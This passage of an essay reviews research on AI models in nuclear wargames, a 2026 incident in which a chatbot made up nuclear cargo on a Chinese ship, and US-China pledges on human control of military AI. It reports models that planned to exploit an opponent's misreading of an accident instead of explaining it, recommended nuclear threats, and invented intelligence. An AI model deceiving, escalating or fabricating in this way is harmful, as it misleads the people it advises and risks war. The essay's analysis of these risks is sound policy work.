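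The accidents are more useful for Klare's argument. Only the side that had an accident knew it was one, and the models sometimes planned to exploit it instead of explaining. After one accident, Gemini wrote that its opponent now probably thought it more reckless than it was, and that it would use this to keep the territory it had won. Inadvertent escalation is harder to undo if an adviser tries to exploit the misunderstanding.

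### Asking the same question five times

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight American and Chinese models on 151 scenarios, without a scoreboard. The researchers come from CSIS, the think tank whose Taiwan game ruled out nuclear weapons, and from Scale AI, a company that builds AI for the US military. Experts in international relations wrote the scenarios, about half of them on escalation in a crisis. The team put different countries in the decision-maker's role and asked each model every version five times, which produced about 380,000 answers.

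Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers. Nuclear threats were much more common, at 8% to 22% depending on the model. GPT-5.2 was also in Payne's study, where it used tactical nuclear weapons in 64% of its games. Part of the gap arises because a game gives a model many chances to strike, but 16 chances at 2% each would produce a nuclear strike in only about 28% of games. The rest presumably comes from Payne's rules, his deadlines and an opponent who keeps escalating.

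The models rarely chose nuclear use, which is reassuring, but their answers were inconsistent. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions, and on 24% a model picked a nuclear option on some tries and a non-nuclear one on others. Jensen and colleagues ran the models at a fairly high temperature, and Elbaum and Panter's results suggest that a lower one would make the answers more consistent. A more consistent model is not necessarily safer, though, since Gemini was the most consistent on escalation and also chose nuclear use most often, at 1.9%.

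The country being advised affected the models' answers more than dramatic language did. Models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Adding sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and raised the idea of a strategic nuclear strike significantly increased the rate for three of the eight models, by four to eight percentage points. Some of the differences between countries may reflect real policy. The researchers read a small sample of answers closely, and a quarter of those written for China mentioned its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first.

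### From games to real advice

None of these experiments had a model advise a leader who then had to decide. A president would also hear from generals and diplomats, and a military system would have its own instructions and documents, which Jensen and colleagues warn could change how a model behaves. Payne adds that newer versions of the models he tested may act differently. Only Lamparth and colleagues had people play the same game as the models. That comparison matters because people escalate in games too, as experts did in the CNAS game when they set off a nuclear weapon near Hawaii.

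The experiments show that a model's advice can depend on a deadline, a line in the prompt or chance. So nobody should act on a single answer from such a system, but a commander with ten minutes to decide may only have time to get one.

The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* raises a related concern, that algorithms may give commanders under pressure a list of options that leaves out more creative solutions. Payne's models, which never conceded anything, seem to support this. However, the models that Jensen and colleagues tested could propose compromises when the format allowed it. On a sample of questions, the models could reject the listed options and suggest their own, and every rejection on arms control came with an offer of conditional cooperation.

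### The Chinese ship

In a real case during the war with Iran in spring 2026, a false intelligence report circulated across the US military, warning that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the incident for CNN on September 18 in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. According to Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026), an analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific had asked a chatbot to analyze the ship's manifest, and the chatbot had made up the nuclear cargo.

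The military prepared to intercept and board the ship. *US Military Nearly Intercepted Chinese Ship After AI-Generated Intelligence Error* (Mehta, 2026) reports that officials found the mistake shortly before the planned operation. It is hard to judge from outside how close the military came to intercepting the ship, because CNN's account of the plans rests on four unnamed sources, according to Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026).

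This is the closest thing to a real example of what Klare has been warning about. An AI system stated a falsehood as fact, at least one person believed it, and it then reached people ready to use force against China, who received it as ordinary intelligence. A human check caught the error, but only after the report had spread and planning had begun.

However, "almost started a war" is an exaggeration. In 1993, American intelligence wrongly reported that the Chinese container ship *Yinhe* was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The US Navy shadowed the ship for weeks, and an inspection in a Saudi port found none. The incident caused a bitter diplomatic quarrel but no fighting. A forced boarding during a war would have been more dangerous, though still several steps short of a nuclear exchange.

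Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care*, complains that the technology industry worries about machines with bad intentions while ignoring a near-disaster that happened under direct human supervision. The chatbot had no aims of its own, but it made an error that somebody passed on. This lesson conflicts with Klare's latest article, which appeared two days later.

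### Who would start the war

Three months before CNN's story, P.W. Singer, who writes about the future of war, argued in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (AI Frontiers, 2026) that studies like Payne's address the wrong question because they assume that a leader would hand a nuclear decision to a machine or follow its advice against his own judgment. Singer thinks that politicians are far too confident in themselves to do either, and that authoritarian rulers are even less willing to share power. He cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which sought AI for nuclear decisions. He argues that armed forces want AI for finding and hitting moving targets in conventional war, whereas nuclear weapons are mostly for large targets chosen in advance.

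Singer disagrees with Klare about how far AI has entered nuclear command, and Klare's "every aspect" looks like the weaker claim. But Singer also argues that AI is already making people more likely to start a nuclear war, because it feeds an arms race, adds to miscalculation and helps to build maneuvering missiles that leave less time to decide. Most of these points fit Klare's own argument. The two differ mainly over remedies. Singer would rather limit the missiles than pursue what he calls symbolic measures to keep AI away from nuclear weapons.

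Singer's argument about leaders doesn't account for cases like the Chinese ship. A president who would never ask a chatbot whether to attack may still act on an intelligence report without knowing that a chatbot wrote part of it, and self-confidence doesn't protect against that. Singer does list fabricated answers among the causes of miscalculation, so the incident fits his broader view better than his reassurance about leaders.

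Robert Peters, a nuclear-policy analyst, was more hopeful, arguing in August 2026 that AI could help leaders understand escalation. Payne's study gives this view some support. His models usually predicted their opponents' moves fairly well, and he thinks models could play thousands of games, rehearsing crises more often than people ever could. But in October the psychologist Paul Slovic and the security scholar Herbert Lin warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that current systems amplify human blind spots.

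The experiments so far support Slovic and Lin. A leader wants to know how a particular opponent will react, but the models that Lamparth and colleagues tested played a pacifist and a sociopath in much the same way. Payne's models made their worst predictions at the most important moments. On the last turn of one game, Gemini forecast a conventional mobilization by GPT-5.2, citing its habit of threatening more than it carried out. GPT-5.2 instead chose a broad nuclear campaign, which the game's accident rule turned into all-out war.

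## Talks with China and the pledge of human control, 2020 to 2026

Klare proposed ways to control military AI before most of the evidence about its dangers appeared. *A Strategy for Reducing the Escalatory Dangers of Emerging Technologies* (Klare, 2020) dealt with AI alongside hypersonic missiles and cyberattacks. He thought no single agreement could cover all of these, and that the United States, China and Russia were on such bad terms that they would have to work up to treaties slowly.

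### Limits on uses instead of numbers

Cold War nuclear treaties limited weapons such as missile launchers, which each side could count fairly well from satellite photographs of the other's silos. Satellites can't track software the same way, because an engineer can load a new program onto a thousand drones without changing how they look. Klare reports the common view that AI is particularly hard to control because it is harder to quantify and monitor than long-range missiles. He accepts that this is a problem, but he also blames the lack of progress on a failure to understand how the new technologies endanger peace. Much of the diplomacy up to then had been about whether autonomous weapons could tell soldiers from civilians. Klare wanted governments to identify and restrict the uses that could turn a conventional war nuclear.

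He proposed five steps, in rough order:

1. Researchers and governments raise awareness of the danger, for instance through hearings in Congress or conferences like one that Germany's foreign ministry held in November 2020.
2. Scientists and arms control experts from the rival countries meet unofficially (Track 2 talks). Government advisers and former officials then join them (Track 1.5 talks).
3. Serving officials, military officers and technical experts hold "strategic stability talks", mainly to learn how the other side sees the risks.
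4. Each country adopts some limits on its own and hopes that its rivals will follow. It could, for example, put barriers in the way of a hasty cyberattack on an enemy's nuclear command.
5. The governments make agreements with each other, starting with nonbinding pledges and moving on to treaties as trust grows.

Klare's first priority for a binding agreement was a ban on using missiles or cyberattacks against another country's nuclear command. He also wanted measures to stop drone swarms from attacking second-strike forces, and strict limits on decision-support systems to keep them under ultimate human control.

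Rules about uses avoid the problem of counting, but each side still has to find out whether the other is obeying. Klare borrows an answer from the nuclear-policy scholar James Acton, who wrote that a pledge not to hack nuclear command systems "would not be verifiable in the traditional sense" but would be "enforceable", because the victim could detect an intrusion and retaliate. That argument is reasonable for cyberattacks, but it doesn't carry over to decision-support software, where there is no victim to notice a violation. Neither Washington nor Beijing would have an obvious way to find out if the other's military let a program choose its targets.

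### Four recommendations

The Arms Control Association published Klare and Liang's brief, addressed to the incoming administration, on November 12, 2024, a week after Donald Trump won the presidential election. American policy already required a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's nuclear decisions. Klare and Liang wanted every other nuclear power to adopt that policy and then go further.

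Klare and Liang first recommend separating the systems that warn of an attack from the ones that authorize the use of nuclear weapons, so that a person has to carry the findings from one to the other. As the United States modernizes its nuclear command systems, they also want Congress and the executive branch to make sure that the new systems keep the old ones' several layers of human oversight and don't acquire unnecessary software functions. A government could take both steps alone and would benefit even if no other government followed. However, a person who reads a warning and passes it on uses up some of the few minutes available. That person also has to doubt the machine, which the analyst behind the false report about the Chinese ship apparently did not do.

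Third, the United States should resume the strategic stability dialogue with Russia that it suspended after the invasion of Ukraine, and start one with China, or ideally hold talks with both together. Klare and Liang hope such talks would lead to "guardrails", formal or informal, and to common standards for testing AI.

The brief's last recommendation is for binding international rules that require people to supervise autonomous weapons at all times and weapons to shut themselves off if they lose radio contact with their controllers. Such rules would have stopped the stray Chinese swarm in Johnson's invasion story. They are also the hardest of the four recommendations to win support for. Armies want autonomous drones partly because an enemy can jam the radio link, and jamming would disable any drone that followed the shutoff rule. The brief doesn't address this problem. Its recommendations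 also omit the ban on attacking nuclear command, which was Klare's first priority in 2020.

### The statement in Lima

Four days later, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Peru. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also stressed the need to consider the risks carefully and to "develop AI technology in the military field in a prudent and responsible manner". The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that the official Chinese summary included the same point about nuclear weapons.

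The pledge appeared in a readout, a government's own summary of a meeting, so it was a political statement and not a treaty. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, made modest claims for it in the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), a transcript of his briefing for reporters. He said it was the first such statement by the two countries and that "you need to start somewhere". He was concerned about the longer-term risk of two nuclear powers with advanced AI being unable to agree on "basically anything" in either field, though he did not think anyone was about to hand nuclear weapons to AI. When a reporter asked whether Trump would carry out the agreement, Sullivan said he had no assurances.

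Another reporter pointed out that China had recently refused to sign a document from a summit in Seoul that ruled out AI in nuclear launches, and asked what had changed. Sullivan said only that there had been no such agreement when Biden and Xi met in California a year earlier. Unofficial talks may be part of the answer. *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war*, published by the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, credits five years of unofficial "Track 2" discussions that Brookings convened with Tsinghua University in Beijing. Brookings is not a neutral judge of its own talks' influence. Still, experts talked first and a nonbinding pledge followed, roughly as Klare had proposed in 2020, although Washington and Beijing skipped the strategic stability talks he had put in between.

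The pledge covers very little. The American policy that Klare and Liang quoted applies to "informing" a nuclear decision as well as making it, so China accepted less than the United States had already required of itself. Brookings illustrates the problem with the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when almost all of President Kennedy's advisers recommended conventional air strikes on the Soviet forces in Cuba. Soviet commanders might well have responded with the nuclear weapons they had there or on submarines nearby. In a similar crisis today, an AI program could recommend or even order such strikes without breaking the pledge, because they would be conventional. Brookings therefore wants the pledge to cover conventional attacks on nuclear weapons too, which is close to what Klare proposed in 2020.

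The pledge also does not cover nuclear alerts. In November 1983, Soviet leaders feared that a NATO exercise called Able Archer was cover for a real attack, and they readied nuclear weapons. Leonard Perroots, an American general, saw this and advised against readying American weapons in response. Today a program could make that choice badly without anyone having decided to use a nuclear weapon.

### What Klare made of it

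No article devoted to the pledge appears in the Arms Control Association's list of Klare's work from October 2024 to December 2025, or among his titles in The Nation up to February 2025. He may have discussed it in passing, or on TomDispatch. The brief is the best guide to his view, and what follows is inferred from it.

Klare would probably have welcomed the pledge, since he and Liang had just asked other nuclear powers to affirm the principle. He would also have thought it inadequate. The brief calls a human in the loop "a starting point" and criticizes such language for not detailing how governments would apply it. The pledge also lacks this detail and fulfills none of the four recommendations.

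Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, reached much the same conclusion in its journal in September 2026. He called the principle necessary but "insufficient", because nuclear powers have no agreed definitions and nobody holds them accountable. He wanted military officials to report regularly on their use of AI in nuclear operations, and independent auditors to check them. Neither the Chinese military nor the Pentagon seems likely to let outsiders audit its nuclear command software.

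### From the United Nations to Shenzhen

Klare's reports on AI diplomacy in this period were mostly about the United Nations. He covered the secretary-general's call for controls on autonomous weapons in October 2024 and a move to expand the UN's discussions of them that December. In November 2025 he reported on how the UN was addressing AI's potential benefits and dangers. His next report, in December 2025, was headlined "U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI".

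Washington had agreed with Beijing on human control only a year before. The Trump administration may have voted against the resolution because it disliked the wording or the forum, so the vote does not prove that it had abandoned the principle. But the vote does hurt the prospects of Klare and Liang's fourth recommendation, because binding global rules on military AI would mean little without two of the three countries that Klare considers the main competitors.

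Talks between Washington and Beijing went better. In September 2026, the two countries' teams discussed AI around the time of their trade consultations, according to *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) from Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. Xi then made a state visit to Washington, after which the governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another round due in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

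*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes the two governments' announcements, which match almost word for word. The most visible difference is that the White House wrote "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese version kept "AI". CBS News reported that the White House claimed both leaders had agreed to use the new term.

The announcements did not define what counts as an incident. If the channel covers military accidents, it could help reduce the danger in Johnson's 85-minute war, in which neither side telephones the other. But officials would have to use it during a crisis, and China had broken off talks over Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. Kimball had hoped for more from the summit and had urged Trump and Xi to open high-level talks on nuclear risks and on rules for AI in nuclear weapons systems.

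The two presidents met again on November 19, at a summit of Pacific countries in Shenzhen. The next day Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, told CNBC that they had reached an understanding on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him giving three versions of it: humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI [super intelligence] makes", AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

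The three versions promise different things. A warship's automatic air defenses would seem to violate the first version but probably not the other two, because shooting down one missile is hardly a major operation.

All three versions cover more than the 2024 pledge, which applied only to nuclear weapons, but they require less of the human, because Bessent used the word "involved" instead of the pledge's "control". A general who takes a minute to review a strike and approves it because the software recommended it is certainly involved. Read literally, the third version forbids almost nothing, since it is hard to imagine a major military operation without any people in it. A nuclear attack would surely count as a major operation, but the Reuters report does not mention nuclear weapons.

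The Chinese account differs from Bessent's. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls on the two countries to coordinate against the safety risks of AI and make sure that it "always remains under human control". His proposal covers civilian as well as military AI, and the article does not report that Trump agreed to it. The article reports that the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship, so the absence of any mention of a deal on military AI is striking. Trump warned at the talks that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

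The 2024 pledge was therefore narrow, but both governments put it in writing. The main public evidence for the 2026 understanding is a television interview with an official who runs neither the military nor the diplomacy. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that, nine days after the Shenzhen meeting, neither government had explained how the understanding would work. Outsiders can't check whether the two countries are keeping either promise. The September agreement is easier to test, because it depends on whether officials meet and answer the phone.

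### Too little, or a mistake altogether

Jack Shanahan, the general who said in 2019 that nuclear command was the one area where he paused, has since retired. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025) welcomes the 2024 pledge but thinks it deals with the easy part. American doctrine divides nuclear command into five functions: managing the forces, planning, monitoring the situation, deciding, and directing the forces after a decision. The pledge is about deciding, but AI could affect the decision through any of the other four functions, or through the conventional sensors and intelligence systems that feed into them. The Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate nuclear command systems.

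A president may not know that a program shaped the advice, so Shanahan would require disclosure from anyone who uses generative AI (the kind that writes text or makes images) for an assessment behind a nuclear option. This is more practical than most of Klare's proposals because it needs no agreement with China. Klare would presumably support it, since the brief makes much the same complaint about the human in the loop.

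Shanahan's article also shows that Klare and Liang were wrong to write that an American-led declaration on military AI recommends keeping humans in the loop for all nuclear decisions. Shanahan notes that the original draft included that clause, but the published version does not mention nuclear weapons.

Shanahan also disagrees with Klare and Liang on the facts. They wrote that the major powers were installing AI in their nuclear command systems, whereas he saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into those systems or into its formal decision procedures. Yet he also quotes testimony from March 2025 that seems to suggest such an intention, in which the head of US Strategic Command said that the command "will use AI/ML to enable and accelerate decision-making" (ML is machine learning).

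Others reject AI arms control altogether, including Michaela Dodge and Michael Hochberg, who called it a "disastrous mistake" in July 2026. The usual argument for this view is that the United States would keep an agreement while a secretive rival cheated undetected. This is a strong argument against the more ambitious proposals. If the United States limited its targeting software on trust and China did not, American forces might suffer for it in a war over Taiwan, and Klare does not explain how either side would check the other's compliance. His suggestion that militaries exchange information about how they delegate decisions to machines would help only if the information were true.

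The same argument is much weaker against the 2024 pledge. If China secretly let a program decide when to launch nuclear weapons, the world would be in more danger, but the United States would not become safer by doing the same. It can keep people in charge of its own launches whatever Beijing does, and it can adopt the first two recommendations in the brief alone just as safely. But promises that are safe to make alone do little to slow a race. Limits that would slow it need verification, and Shanahan thought even a formal agreement to keep AI from launching nuclear weapons was unlikely in the near term.

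Klare wrote in 2020 that the full range of nuclear dangers could be addressed only if tensions between the great powers eased. Bessent insisted that competition would not affect the Shenzhen understanding. In the same interview, he argued that American companies had to keep their lead in AI because it was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models. Three days before the two presidents met, the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips.
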